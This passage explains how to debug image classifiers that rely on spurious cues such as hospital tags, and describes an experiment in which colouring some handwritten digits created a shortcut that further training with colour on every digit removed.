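Debugging doesn't require removing the concept from the network, though, because a network can encode a hospital tag without harm if the tag doesn't affect its diagnosis. Konz and colleagues measured only whether a probe could read the concept, so editing the data could still change how a network uses it. The edit should break the link between the cue and the label, for example by adding tags to scans of older children.

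Anders and colleagues tested this kind of edit on handwritten digits. They coloured 20 per cent of the images of one digit and trained several networks on the partly coloured dataset. All scored about 99 per cent on similar test data. When every test image was coloured, some fell to as little as 10 per cent, the score a network would get by always naming the same digit. The researchers then continued training with 20 per cent of the images of every digit coloured. Afterwards, the networks did almost as well on the fully coloured test as on the ordinary one.
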